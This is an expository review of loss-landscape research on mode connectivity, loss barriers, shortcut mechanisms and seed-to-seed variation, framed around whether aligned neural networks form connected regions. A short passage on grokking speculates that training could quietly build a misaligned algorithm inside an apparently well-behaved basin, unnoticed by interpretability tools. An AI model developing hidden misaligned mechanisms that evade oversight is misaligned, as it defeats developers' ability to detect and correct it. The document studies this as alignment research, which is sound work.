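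Their experiments with language models look more like the wide case. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along a one-bend path from a model trained with AdamW (loss 3.51) to one trained with Muon (loss 3.48). A measure of how evenly a layer acts on different directions of its input rose steadily from 61 to 140 along the path, and the models in the middle had values that neither optimiser typically produces.

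### One changed weight

A difference much smaller than the choice of optimiser can change which basin training reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and the same sequence of random events, so the copies would have stayed identical if left alone. Changing a single weight in one copy at the start of training left a large barrier on the straight line between the trained networks.

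This sensitivity fades quickly. The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the starting weights created a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower build-up of the step size made early training less sensitive, but even combining them didn't remove the barriers.

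Weight matching didn't lower these barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, rather than the same function with its neurons reordered. Copies with larger barriers also had less similar internal responses, which supports that reading. The failed matching is weaker evidence by itself, because at this width matching leaves large barriers even between networks with unrelated starting weights.

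Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning, and changes had to be orders of magnitude larger to send two copies to different basins. More pretraining usually made image classifiers more stable, but it didn't always do so for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version pretrained longest had the largest barriers. OLMo, a newer language model, also became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. These results count against Kirk's suggestion that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less path dependent.

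Given the results of Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues, a curved low-loss path probably still connects two copies on either side of such a barrier. A single weight can therefore determine which basin training ends in without taking the network out of the larger connected region.

### Low loss along a path is not alignment along it

Nearly all of these experiments measure loss or accuracy along a path using data of the same kind as the training data. They are good evidence that the minimisers of many wide networks are connected, but the aligned minimisers could still form several separate regions.

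In the two-weight network, for instance, all the minimisers lie on the line u + v = 1. Suppose the designers would accept a network that relies almost entirely on shape or almost entirely on colour, but not a mixture, because a mixture gives an output near 0 when the two disagree. The acceptable solutions then form two short segments of the line, one near (1, 0) and the other near (0, 1). The training loss is 0 everywhere between the segments, but every zero-loss path from one to the other passes through networks the designers would reject.

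A search for a low-loss path would not reveal bad behaviour along the path, because it minimises only the training loss. The search could also penalise bad behaviour, but the designers would need a test that detects it.

A path also has no width, and the triangle that Ito and colleagues found has only two dimensions in a space with far more. The connected region could still be broad everywhere or be mostly narrow passages.

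Zhang and colleagues measured loss on unfamiliar text along some of their paths between models trained with different optimisers. They tested one path, between two models trained on encyclopedia text, on a collection of stories. Loss rose slightly above the weighted average of the two endpoint losses on the familiar text, but fell below that average on the stories. Performance on new kinds of data can therefore change along a path where loss on familiar text is nearly flat, and the mechanism the network uses may change too. The change here was an improvement, but loss on unfamiliar text is a distant proxy for behaving as intended.

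## Do loss barriers separate different ways of solving a task?

A curved path can keep the training loss low while the networks along it change how they solve the task. Straight lines might be more informative. If a barrier appeared on the straight line whenever two networks used different mechanisms, developers could sort training runs by mechanism without guessing in advance which unusual inputs to test. ("Mechanism" here means the input features a network relies on, except where the text says otherwise.)

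The three-layer network described earlier, which predicts u³·x₁ + v³·x₂, behaves this way. Shape (x₁) and colour (x₂) agree in every training example, so the solution (1, 0), which relies on shape, and the solution (0, 1), which relies on colour, both have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, u and v are both ½, so the output is only a quarter of the target and the loss is 0.56. The curve u³ + v³ = 1 connects the same two solutions at zero loss. The mechanism changes along both paths, since the output for an input with shape 1 and colour −1 falls from 1 to −1.

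### Planting a cue in photographs

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They treat an image as generated from independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one attribute but not the others. A network is invariant to an intervention if the intervention doesn't raise its loss, and two networks share a mechanism if they are invariant to the same interventions.

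They argue that testing one attribute at a time is enough, because a network that ignores each of two changes also ignores both together. Ten attributes would then require ten tests instead of 1,023. But their proof assumes that the network ignores the first change even in images that already contain the second. A network that took a majority vote among three redundant cues would pass all three single tests and still fail when two of the cues changed.

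Nobody can change the attributes of ordinary photographs one by one, so Lubana and colleagues planted an extra attribute, which they call a cue. In their simplest data set, each CIFAR-10 photograph contains a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depends on the object's class. In a version with 100 classes, the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. In another data set, each photograph sits next to a picture of clothing that reveals the class. Networks learn such cues much more easily than they learn to recognise objects. Four test sets show which of the two a network uses:

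| Test set | What changes | Network using only the cue | Network ignoring the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With cue | Nothing | Right | Right |
| Without cue | The cue disappears | Guesses | Right |
| Randomised cue | The cue points to a random class | Follows the wrong cue | Right |
| Randomised image | Another photograph replaces the original, but the cue stays | Gives the cue's class | Matches the cue only by chance |

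They then searched for paths between networks trained with the cue and networks trained without it. Quadratic paths, which are smooth curves bent towards a third weight setting, connected them at low loss, but straight lines did not, even after neuron matching. Accuracy on the altered test sets changed along the curves, so none of the curves kept one mechanism throughout.

That last result follows partly from the definitions, because a path from a network that uses the cue to one that ignores it must change mechanism somewhere. For alignment, it would be more useful to know whether two separately trained networks that both ignore the cue have a path between them on which every network ignores it. In the image experiments, the paths that kept one mechanism connected a cue-reliant network to a fine-tuned copy that still relied on the cue.

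### Fine-tuning that leaves the cue in place

Lubana and colleagues made those copies to try to remove the reliance on the cue. They fine-tuned networks that had been trained with the cue, using images without it. With small or medium step sizes, a straight low-loss line usually still connected the fine-tuned network to its original, and both networks responded to the altered images in the same way. With large steps, a barrier appeared and the mechanism changed. A barrier and a changed mechanism also appeared when the cue had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. Such a network had learned nothing else about the photographs, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

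In a further test, the networks were fine-tuned on only 2,500 clean images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10 networks originally trained with the cue in 80 per cent of images. A high figure in the last column means that the network relied on the cue rather than the photograph.

| Method | Without cue | With cue | Randomised cue | Randomised image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
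| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

After fine-tuning with small steps, the network recognised 69.9 per cent of objects when there was no cue, so it had learned something about objects. But when the cue and the photograph disagreed, it still followed the cue about nine times out of ten. A test on clean images, the kind used for the fine-tuning, would not have revealed this reliance on the cue.

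The method in the last row uses the supposed link between barriers and mechanisms by adding two terms to the loss on clean images. One pushes the network to a point separated from the original network by a loss barrier. The other pushes the network to have similar internal responses to images with and without the cue. Together they nearly eliminated the reliance on the cue, which suggests that barriers and mechanisms are related.

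Removing one term at a time supports this. On CIFAR-10, the barrier term alone still gave 9.7 per cent in the last column, while the other term alone gave 23.5. On the 100-class version, the figure was 27.9 per cent with both terms, 36.7 with only the barrier term and 95.1 with only the other. However, with the barrier term alone, some networks learned to avoid the class that the cue pointed to, which is another way of relying on the cue. Forcing a barrier can therefore move a network away from one mechanism without leading it to the intended one.

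### Two clusters of language models

Mechanisms can also differ when nobody plants a cue. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. Their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, both set by the random seed.

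One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model can do fairly well by answering yes whenever the two sentences share the same words. The HANS diagnostic test includes pairs where this shortcut fails. Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on these pairs with the five that did worst. Loss on ordinary test data was low along straight lines between copies in the same group, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier.

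To compare all the copies, they defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two networks:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over 0 ≤ γ, β ≤ 1 of barrier( γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂ , βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂ )

The usual barrier can miss a bump between two dips. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier is 0. But between the two points with loss 0.1, it rises to 0.3, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

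Grouping the copies by convexity gap gave two clusters. On ordinary test data, the larger cluster averaged 84.4 per cent and the smaller one, with 12 members, 83.9 per cent. On the HANS pairs with shared words, the larger averaged 30.1 per cent and the smaller 9.6 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so neither cluster does the task as intended. Copies in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster use grammatical structure, but they take a different shortcut and assume that any complete part of a sentence must be true. That assumption fails for "If it rained, the match stopped", which does not imply "It rained".

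Models trained to spot duplicate questions also formed two clusters. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 models stood apart from the rest and did best on unfamiliar sentences.

Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better than sharp ones, so Juneja and colleagues also measured how far the loss could rise within a tiny box around each network's weights. This sharpness predicted HANS scores poorly, much worse than cluster membership did. Grouping networks by the plain distance between their weights also gave strong clusters that predicted the scores, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that distance may matter rather than the barrier. The clusters also differ slightly in ordinary accuracy, so some of the difference on HANS could reflect general quality.

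Models mostly stayed in the same cluster as training went on. In the duplicate-question models, copies near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes drifted towards the other one, but copies well inside either cluster moved closer to its centre. The path-dependence view predicts this kind of stability, which might let developers detect a bad strategy before training ends.

The clustering may also depend on the base model and the training recipe. RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters, although its barriers were about as large as BERT's. In BERT, training the final layer first and then the rest of the network removed most of the clustering.

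Curved paths still connected the clusters. Loss on ordinary data stayed nearly constant along them, but loss on HANS peaked partway. This is the danger described in the last section, observed in real models. On straight lines between copies from the weaker group, however, HANS loss was lower in the middle than at the ends. By this measure, that basin contained networks that generalised better than the trained copies, although accuracy did not improve consistently.

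### Where the link breaks down

Lubana and colleagues argue that, with enough neurons, a low-loss path always exists between networks with different mechanisms. Their argument rests on two older theorems, one of which, by Şimşek and colleagues, needs only one extra neuron per layer. A reader commenting on the online essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* objects that this theorem assumes there is only one solution, apart from reordering the neurons, in which case there would be no distinct mechanisms to connect.

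The other theorem allows distinct mechanisms but requires an extremely wide network. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that all minimisers are connected if the first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples. The theorem therefore requires 100,000 neurons for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) reduces this to 50,001 and shows that the low-loss set can be disconnected at 50,000.

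Nguyen's argument is easiest to follow when no training input is a weighted sum of the others:

1. Gradually change the later layers of the first network into those of the second, adjusting the first layer so that the outputs on the training examples stay the same.
2. The networks now differ only in their first layers. Change each first layer so that the outputs on the training examples move in a straight line towards one shared set of better outputs.
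3. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of those outputs, so it never rises above its starting value, and the two routes meet.

Every step controls only the outputs on training examples. The networks along the path could produce almost any output on other inputs, so even a proof for ordinary widths wouldn't show that aligned solutions are connected. The experiments with planted cues are better evidence about real networks, because they found low-loss curves in networks without such width.

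Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line connects two networks after allowing for symmetries, the networks use different mechanisms. They offer a theorem about networks with one hidden layer as confirmation, but it proves the converse, that no straight low-loss line connects two such networks if they rely on features of different complexity. Along such a line, the output on each training example would have to stay constant, which requires each hidden neuron to activate for the same examples in both networks. Features of different complexity make the neurons activate for different examples.

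The converse can fail when the features are equally simple. In the two-weight network, a straight zero-loss line connects a solution that relies on shape to one that relies on colour. Lubana and colleagues accept this exception for linear models but expect it to be rare in practice, because training would normally pick up both features at once. In the three-layer network, a barrier separates the same two mechanisms, so whether a barrier appears depends on the architecture as well as the mechanisms.

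The conjecture is hard to test because a barrier can also remain when the matching procedure misses a symmetry. The barriers between matched ResNet-20 networks, for example, may reflect different mechanisms or imperfect matching. This is less of a problem for the BERT copies, which share their pretrained weights. When Juneja and colleagues tried to match neurons within each attention head, the procedure left the neurons in their existing order.

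Newer experiments suggest that loss barriers are only loosely associated with different ways of solving a task. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found that networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. But some simple networks had a straight low-loss line between them even though their weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, while some deep networks were very similar and still had a barrier between them. Accuracy also fell by up to 15 per cent along some lines with only a small loss barrier.

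### Two algorithms in one network

The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* questions whether a basin corresponds to a single mechanism, here meaning an internal computation. Its example is grokking, which people often picture as a network first memorising its training examples, then drifting along the bottom of a memorisation basin until it happens to find a way into the basin of the general rule.

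According to the essay, however, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that when a small network learned modular addition, circuits for the general rule began to form almost at the start of training, while memorisation still produced nearly all the answers. Each training step mostly improved the memorisation but also slightly improved these circuits. Test loss began to fall only when the circuits were almost finished.

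If large models learn this way too, a developer could not rely on widening the basin of a well-behaved algorithm to keep a model aligned. The model might stay in that basin while training slowly built a misaligned algorithm with lower loss, and researchers using interpretability tools might mistake the early stages for noise. The essay presents this as speculation and notes that grokking networks have far more capacity relative to their data than real language models do.

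One commenter replies that a basin, properly defined, contains only one algorithm, so a network enters a new basin whenever it gains a piece of circuitry. On that definition, the network passes through dozens of basins, but you can't tell from the training loss when it moves from one to the next. Another commenter asks how the essay fits with the work of Lubana, Juneja and their colleagues. A reply in the thread says that their results concern straight lines between networks, and training does not move in a straight line. The two positions are compatible, because a barrier may indicate that two finished networks work differently even if smooth progress during training does not show that only one algorithm is developing.

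*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* also describes a network moving between mechanisms without crossing a barrier in training loss. In its account, only part of the region with low training loss also has low loss on held-out sums. After the network gets every training answer right, its training loss can keep falling as its confidence grows, and these further changes to its weights can move it into the part where it generalises.

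Whether the network generalizes depends on which examples it trains on. One experiment always put a + b and b + a together, either in the training set or in the held-out set. The network, training method and number of training examples stayed the same, but accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low across ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as the share of pairs kept together fell to about 70 per cent.

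### Connected networks that resist attack

All of these experiments define a region by its loss on a task and then examine how behaviour varies inside it. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) also tried to connect networks within a set whose members must also be adversarially robust, meaning that they still classify an image correctly after an attacker has changed its pixels slightly to cause a mistake. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had reported a barrier between robust networks, with the loss on attacked images rising along the path even when the path could curve.

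Tatro and colleagues first matched the two networks' neurons by their responses. They then trained a curve between the networks in the usual way, except that at each step they altered the training images to fool the network picked on the curve.

On CIFAR-100, matching greatly reduced the barrier in accuracy on attacked images, but didn't always remove it. For ResNet32, the network in the middle of the curve was more accurate than those at the two ends, by 5.3 percentage points on ordinary images and 1.3 points on attacked ones. The results were less clear for GoogLeNet, the largest design, because its curves overfitted and Tatro and colleagues had to stop training them early. They conclude that the barrier in the earlier work came mostly from the order of the neurons.

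This is the closest existing test of whether a set defined by more than ordinary training loss is connected, and it found that the set largely is. However, robustness is easier to search for than alignment, because a program can generate as many attacked images as needed and the correct label for each one is known. Developers can't generate on demand all the situations in which a misaligned model would misbehave.

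### Testing a path for aligned behaviour

A direct test for alignment would begin with two assistants from separate post-training runs that both pass the same behavioural tests. Researchers would match their neurons, train a low-loss curve between them and test the models along it. If F(t) is the share of tests that the model at point t fails, they could measure a behavioural version of the loss barrier:

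behaviour barrier = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of { F(t) − [(1 − t)F(0) + tF(1)] }

If the models at the two ends fail 2 and 4 per cent of the tests and the model halfway between them fails 30 per cent, the behaviour barrier is at least 27 percentage points.

The tests would need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything, or was too damaged to write sensible text, would look safe. If a curve trained only for low loss had a behaviour barrier, a second search could penalise bad behaviour directly, as Tatro and colleagues did for robustness. Researchers would then have to judge the new curve on tests the search had not used. A curve that passed would be good evidence that the two assistants lie in one connected region of models that pass such tests. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that they do not.

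No experiment of this kind on separately aligned language models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest one, described in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), copied blocks of weights from a safety-trained model into its unaligned base model and measured how often the hybrid refused malicious requests. In two pairs of models, most of the refusal behaviour that carried over came from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, especially those near the middle of the network. But adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes made the hybrid refuse less often. Refusal therefore may not rise steadily as weights move towards an aligned model, so researchers would have to test many points along a path to avoid missing a dip.

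They would also have to decide whether the path must preserve only the behaviour or the internal computation as well. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the circuit responsible for refusals in the language model Llama-3-8B during safety training. The overlap between the circuits at consecutive checkpoints fell from 1.00 to 0.78, and the overlap with the base model's circuit fell to about 0.60. The same model could also contain several working refusal circuits that shared only some of their parts. Every model on a path could therefore refuse the same requests while the circuits that produce the refusals changed.

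## How much do identically trained networks differ on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can also train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and compare how the copies behave on unfamiliar inputs. This lets them study the set of good solutions without tracing paths through it. The results show how often training ends in each kind of solution, but not how those solutions are arranged in weight space.

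### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretrained weights and differed only in their random seed. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of the examples.

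The copies differed much more on HANS, the diagnostic test from the last section. It has 30 kinds of sentence pair, and in half of them the second sentence seems to follow from the first but doesn't. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of these harder kinds, where guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
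| Swapped nouns | "The pilot thanked the nurse", so "The nurse thanked the pilot" | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Added phrase | "The pilot near the nurse thanked the cook", so "The cook thanked the nurse" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Condition | "Unless the pilot slept, the nurse left", so "The pilot slept" | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| Passive | "The pilot was thanked by the nurse", so "The pilot thanked the nurse" | 0 | 1 | 4 |

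Nearly every copy made the same mistake on passive sentences, but results on sentences with swapped nouns depended heavily on the random seed. The same set of training runs can therefore fail to behave as intended in the same way on some inputs and in different ways on others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, which would make the choice between them arbitrary. They propose using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They did not examine the loss surface, and the low-loss curves that Juneja and colleagues found between such copies make it unlikely that the minima are isolated.

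McCoy and colleagues expected the copies to vary even more if pretraining were repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. Scores on HANS and on most of their other language tests depended on the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. A copy's accuracy on ordinary sentences hardly predicted its HANS score (rank correlation 0.07), and its score on one diagnostic test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another.

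### Photographs, eyes and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues ran similar comparisons on several other kinds of model. They tested the 50 image classifiers from the first section on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings. They also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies.

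| Test images | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread between copies was up to about twenty times as large on altered images as on ordinary ones, and it varied a lot with the type of alteration. The copies that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the best on altered ones.

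The same problem appeared in medical models, where it could harm patients. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training than on ordinary test images. Two had almost identical confidence patterns on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the fifth.

Another experiment measured reliance on gender stereotypes. The models had learned to score how similar two sentences are, and they were tested on pairs such as a sentence about a doctor and the same sentence about a man or a woman. Across the 100 copies, the correlation between these scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the original task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A developer who trained the model once could not have told from its performance on the original task how strongly it relied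 on the stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such a test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method.

### How much of the difference is noise

Equally good copies will still get slightly different scores on any finite test. Suppose a test has 10,000 images, and every copy always gets 9,000 of them right and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000. If these outcomes are independent, the scores will have a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

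Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most differences between seeds on ordinary tests are due to chance. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best network beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.149 points. He then split the test images in half. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

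To estimate how much real variation remains, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent chance errors would produce. For a large test of n images, this is approximately

real variance = observed variance − (1/n²) × sum over test images of p(1 − p)

where p is the share of copies that get an image right. Chance alone predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

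The copies still disagreed about individual images. In a longer training run, two copies with different seeds gave different labels to 5.19 per cent of the images. Changing a single starting weight by 0.1 per cent produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14 per cent. These disagreements follow a pattern found in earlier research. If 30 to 40 per cent of copies label a group of images "cat", about 30 to 40 per cent of those images are cats. The copies therefore disagree mostly about ambiguous images, and their overall accuracy hardly varies.

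On unfamiliar images, Jordan found real differences. He trained a larger classifier 1,000 times on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation on five test sets:

| Test images | Real standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| New photographs collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| Sketches | 0.257 |

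Accuracy on sketches has a standard deviation of 0.257 points across copies, so a set of 50 will typically include two that differ by more than a point. Jordan doesn't know why the differences appear when the images change. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly found that randomly distributed errors could explain the variation between copies on ordinary photographs, but not on ObjectNet.

Jordan's objection therefore applies to ordinary tests but not to the main results on unfamiliar inputs. It can't explain the BERT results. Even on a test of only 100 sentence pairs, independent chance errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the standard deviation of the copies' scores on swapped nouns was 17 points. Some of the smaller findings are less secure. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether a skin-disease classifier's accuracy on particular skin types varied between seeds,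 and chance could easily explain the variation on three of the four types they tested.

Jordan also found that, for most pairs of image collections, a copy's score on one was almost uncorrelated with its score on the other. A copy that did unusually well on sketches was no more likely than others to do well on ObjectNet. If safety behaviour varies in the same way, choosing the seed that does best on one kind of unusual request would not yield a model that is safer on other kinds.

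### Proofs of robustness

The largest spread appears in a study of robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network to read handwritten digits and stopped each when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. For each of 100 test images, a program then tried to prove that changing any of the pixels by up to a set amount could not alter the network's answer. When that amount was 0.007, the program succeeded for 54.3 per cent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the copies. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points.

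The type of measurement accounts for some of this contrast. The average share of proven images fell from 81.6 per cent at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A difference between copies of only about 0.001 in the size of change they could tolerate, a seventh of the limit, would be enough to produce the observed spread. The program also had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean a damaging change exists.

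The differences between the digit networks were still real. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the copies' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. For networks trained to find frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83, depending on the limit, so noise probably explains more of the spread in their scores. Researchers can easily mistake such differences for progress. Le and Cao list eleven papers that report gains in certified robustness of at most 9.85 points with no measure of uncertainty.

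### Runs that split into two groups

In some experiments, the copies fall into two groups with few in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, one group of copies got most of the 40-digit sums right and another got almost none right.

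A strict scoring rule can create such a gap. If a sum counts as correct only when all 40 digits are right, a network that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will solve about 1.5 per cent of the sums. At 99 per cent per digit, it will solve 67 per cent. Copies that differed only slightly on each digit could then look like successes and failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which has no cutoff:

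error = average over test sums of the largest loss on any one digit

The two groups remained, although they were less distinct on a similar counting task.

A grammar experiment is closer to the problem of alignment, because its training data fit two rules. The networks learned to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front, and the rule could be to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. In "The dog does chase the cats that do run", these are the same verb, so both rules give the right question. In "The dog that doesn't bark does run", only moving the main one works, and the training questions included no cases like this. On such sentences, most six-layer networks always applied the main-verb rule, but some always applied the first-verb rule and scored 0.

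Zhao and colleagues also looked for a split in larger language models. Repeating the pretraining would have cost too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training all the weights on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each set-up, they trained 80 copies that started with different random weights in those two layers.

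When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored near 0 because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0 and the other 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all the copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the higher scores mainly show that a model had learned to choose one of the options. The split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group. But the loss on the training data formed one smooth peak, so a developer watching training would not have noticed the two groups.

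Identically trained networks don't split into two groups in every experiment. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects were the same, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. In one combination, four networks judged unfamiliar kinds of object almost perfectly and the fifth did much worse. In another, two of the five did much worse. No other combination showed such a split.

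### What each pattern implies about weight space

The experiments show three patterns, and the same few checks can tell them apart.

| Pattern | How to recognise it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise around one behaviour | Copies that lead on half of the test have no lead on the other half | Jordan's classifiers on ordinary photographs |
| Continuous spread | The lead persists, and scores fill the range between best and worst | Jordan's classifiers on sketches |
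| Distinct clusters | The lead persists, and a gap remains when the measure has no cutoff | The six-layer grammar networks |

Of the three, only clusters suggest separate regions. If a barrier divided two kinds of solution, training would end on one side or the other, and few copies would show intermediate behaviour. A continuous spread fits better with a connected set along which behaviour changes gradually, as in the two-weight network, where different seeds end at slightly different points on one line.

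But clusters can also form within a connected region. In the three-layer network described earlier, nearly all runs rely almost entirely on shape or almost entirely on colour, yet all the solutions lie on one curve of zero loss. A gap between clusters therefore shows that training seldom stops in the gap, but not whether the loss there is high or low.

McCoy's 100 BERT copies are a real example. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing them by HANS score gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by basin. Yet curved low-loss paths join such groups, as the last section described. The HANS scores alone might not have revealed the two groups, because a wide range of scores, like the range on swapped nouns, can come from one group or from two.

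Similar behaviour doesn't prove that solutions are connected either. The two branches of the a·b·x network compute exactly the same function, yet every path between them crosses a barrier. Researchers have to search for a path between two clusters to find out whether they are connected.

The number of seeds limits what any of these comparisons can reveal. If 5 per cent of runs end in a bad cluster, the chance of missing it is 77 per cent with five runs, 36 per cent with 20 and about 1 in 28,000 with 200. Developers of the largest models can't afford anywhere near 200 pretraining runs, so a rare cluster could easily go unnoticed until a model ended up in it.

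Developers would benefit if they could recognise an unusual copy from its internal responses to familiar inputs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tried this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* with several groups of models, including McCoy's 100 copies. Differences in internal responses sometimes predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but in one comparison no measure did better than chance.

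### Whether larger models agree more

The best evidence that scale makes copies more alike comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared five seeds of each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 to 410 million weights. At many points in training, they measured the average KL divergence between the copies' predictions of the next token. The copies went through four phases:

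1. Until about step 16, all copies gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the distance between them barely changed.
2. Until about step 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they quickly grew apart as they began to use the context.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

In the third phase, the copies' predictions diverged while each copy was still improving. For example, two copies might both start by giving the correct next word a probability of 1 per cent, because that is how common the word is. If one later gives it 30 per cent and the other 60 per cent, both have improved, but their predictions now differ. Comparing copies in mid-training is therefore a poor guide to how similar the finished models will be.

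Copies of the larger models became alike again faster, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Copies came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens, where they agreed least, they ended further apart than at the start. All of this text was of the same kind as the training data, so rare tokens are the closest thing in the experiment to unfamiliar inputs.

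Results for other models are mixed. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of the smaller image classifier disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 25 per cent for the larger one. But copies of the larger classifier shared a pretrained starting point and made fewer mistakes, both of which would reduce disagreement regardless of size. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied more among copies of the larger classifier.

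Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The difference probably reflects unstable training more than size itself, since researchers he cites suggest that gentler training settings can reduce it.

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, when MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, copies of the smaller model split into two groups, but all copies of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25 per cent or higher. Copies of the larger model also split into two groups when there was less MMLU data. The larger model's size seems to have lowered the amount of MMLU data at which the split occurred, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the larger model was also trained for five passes through the data instead of two.

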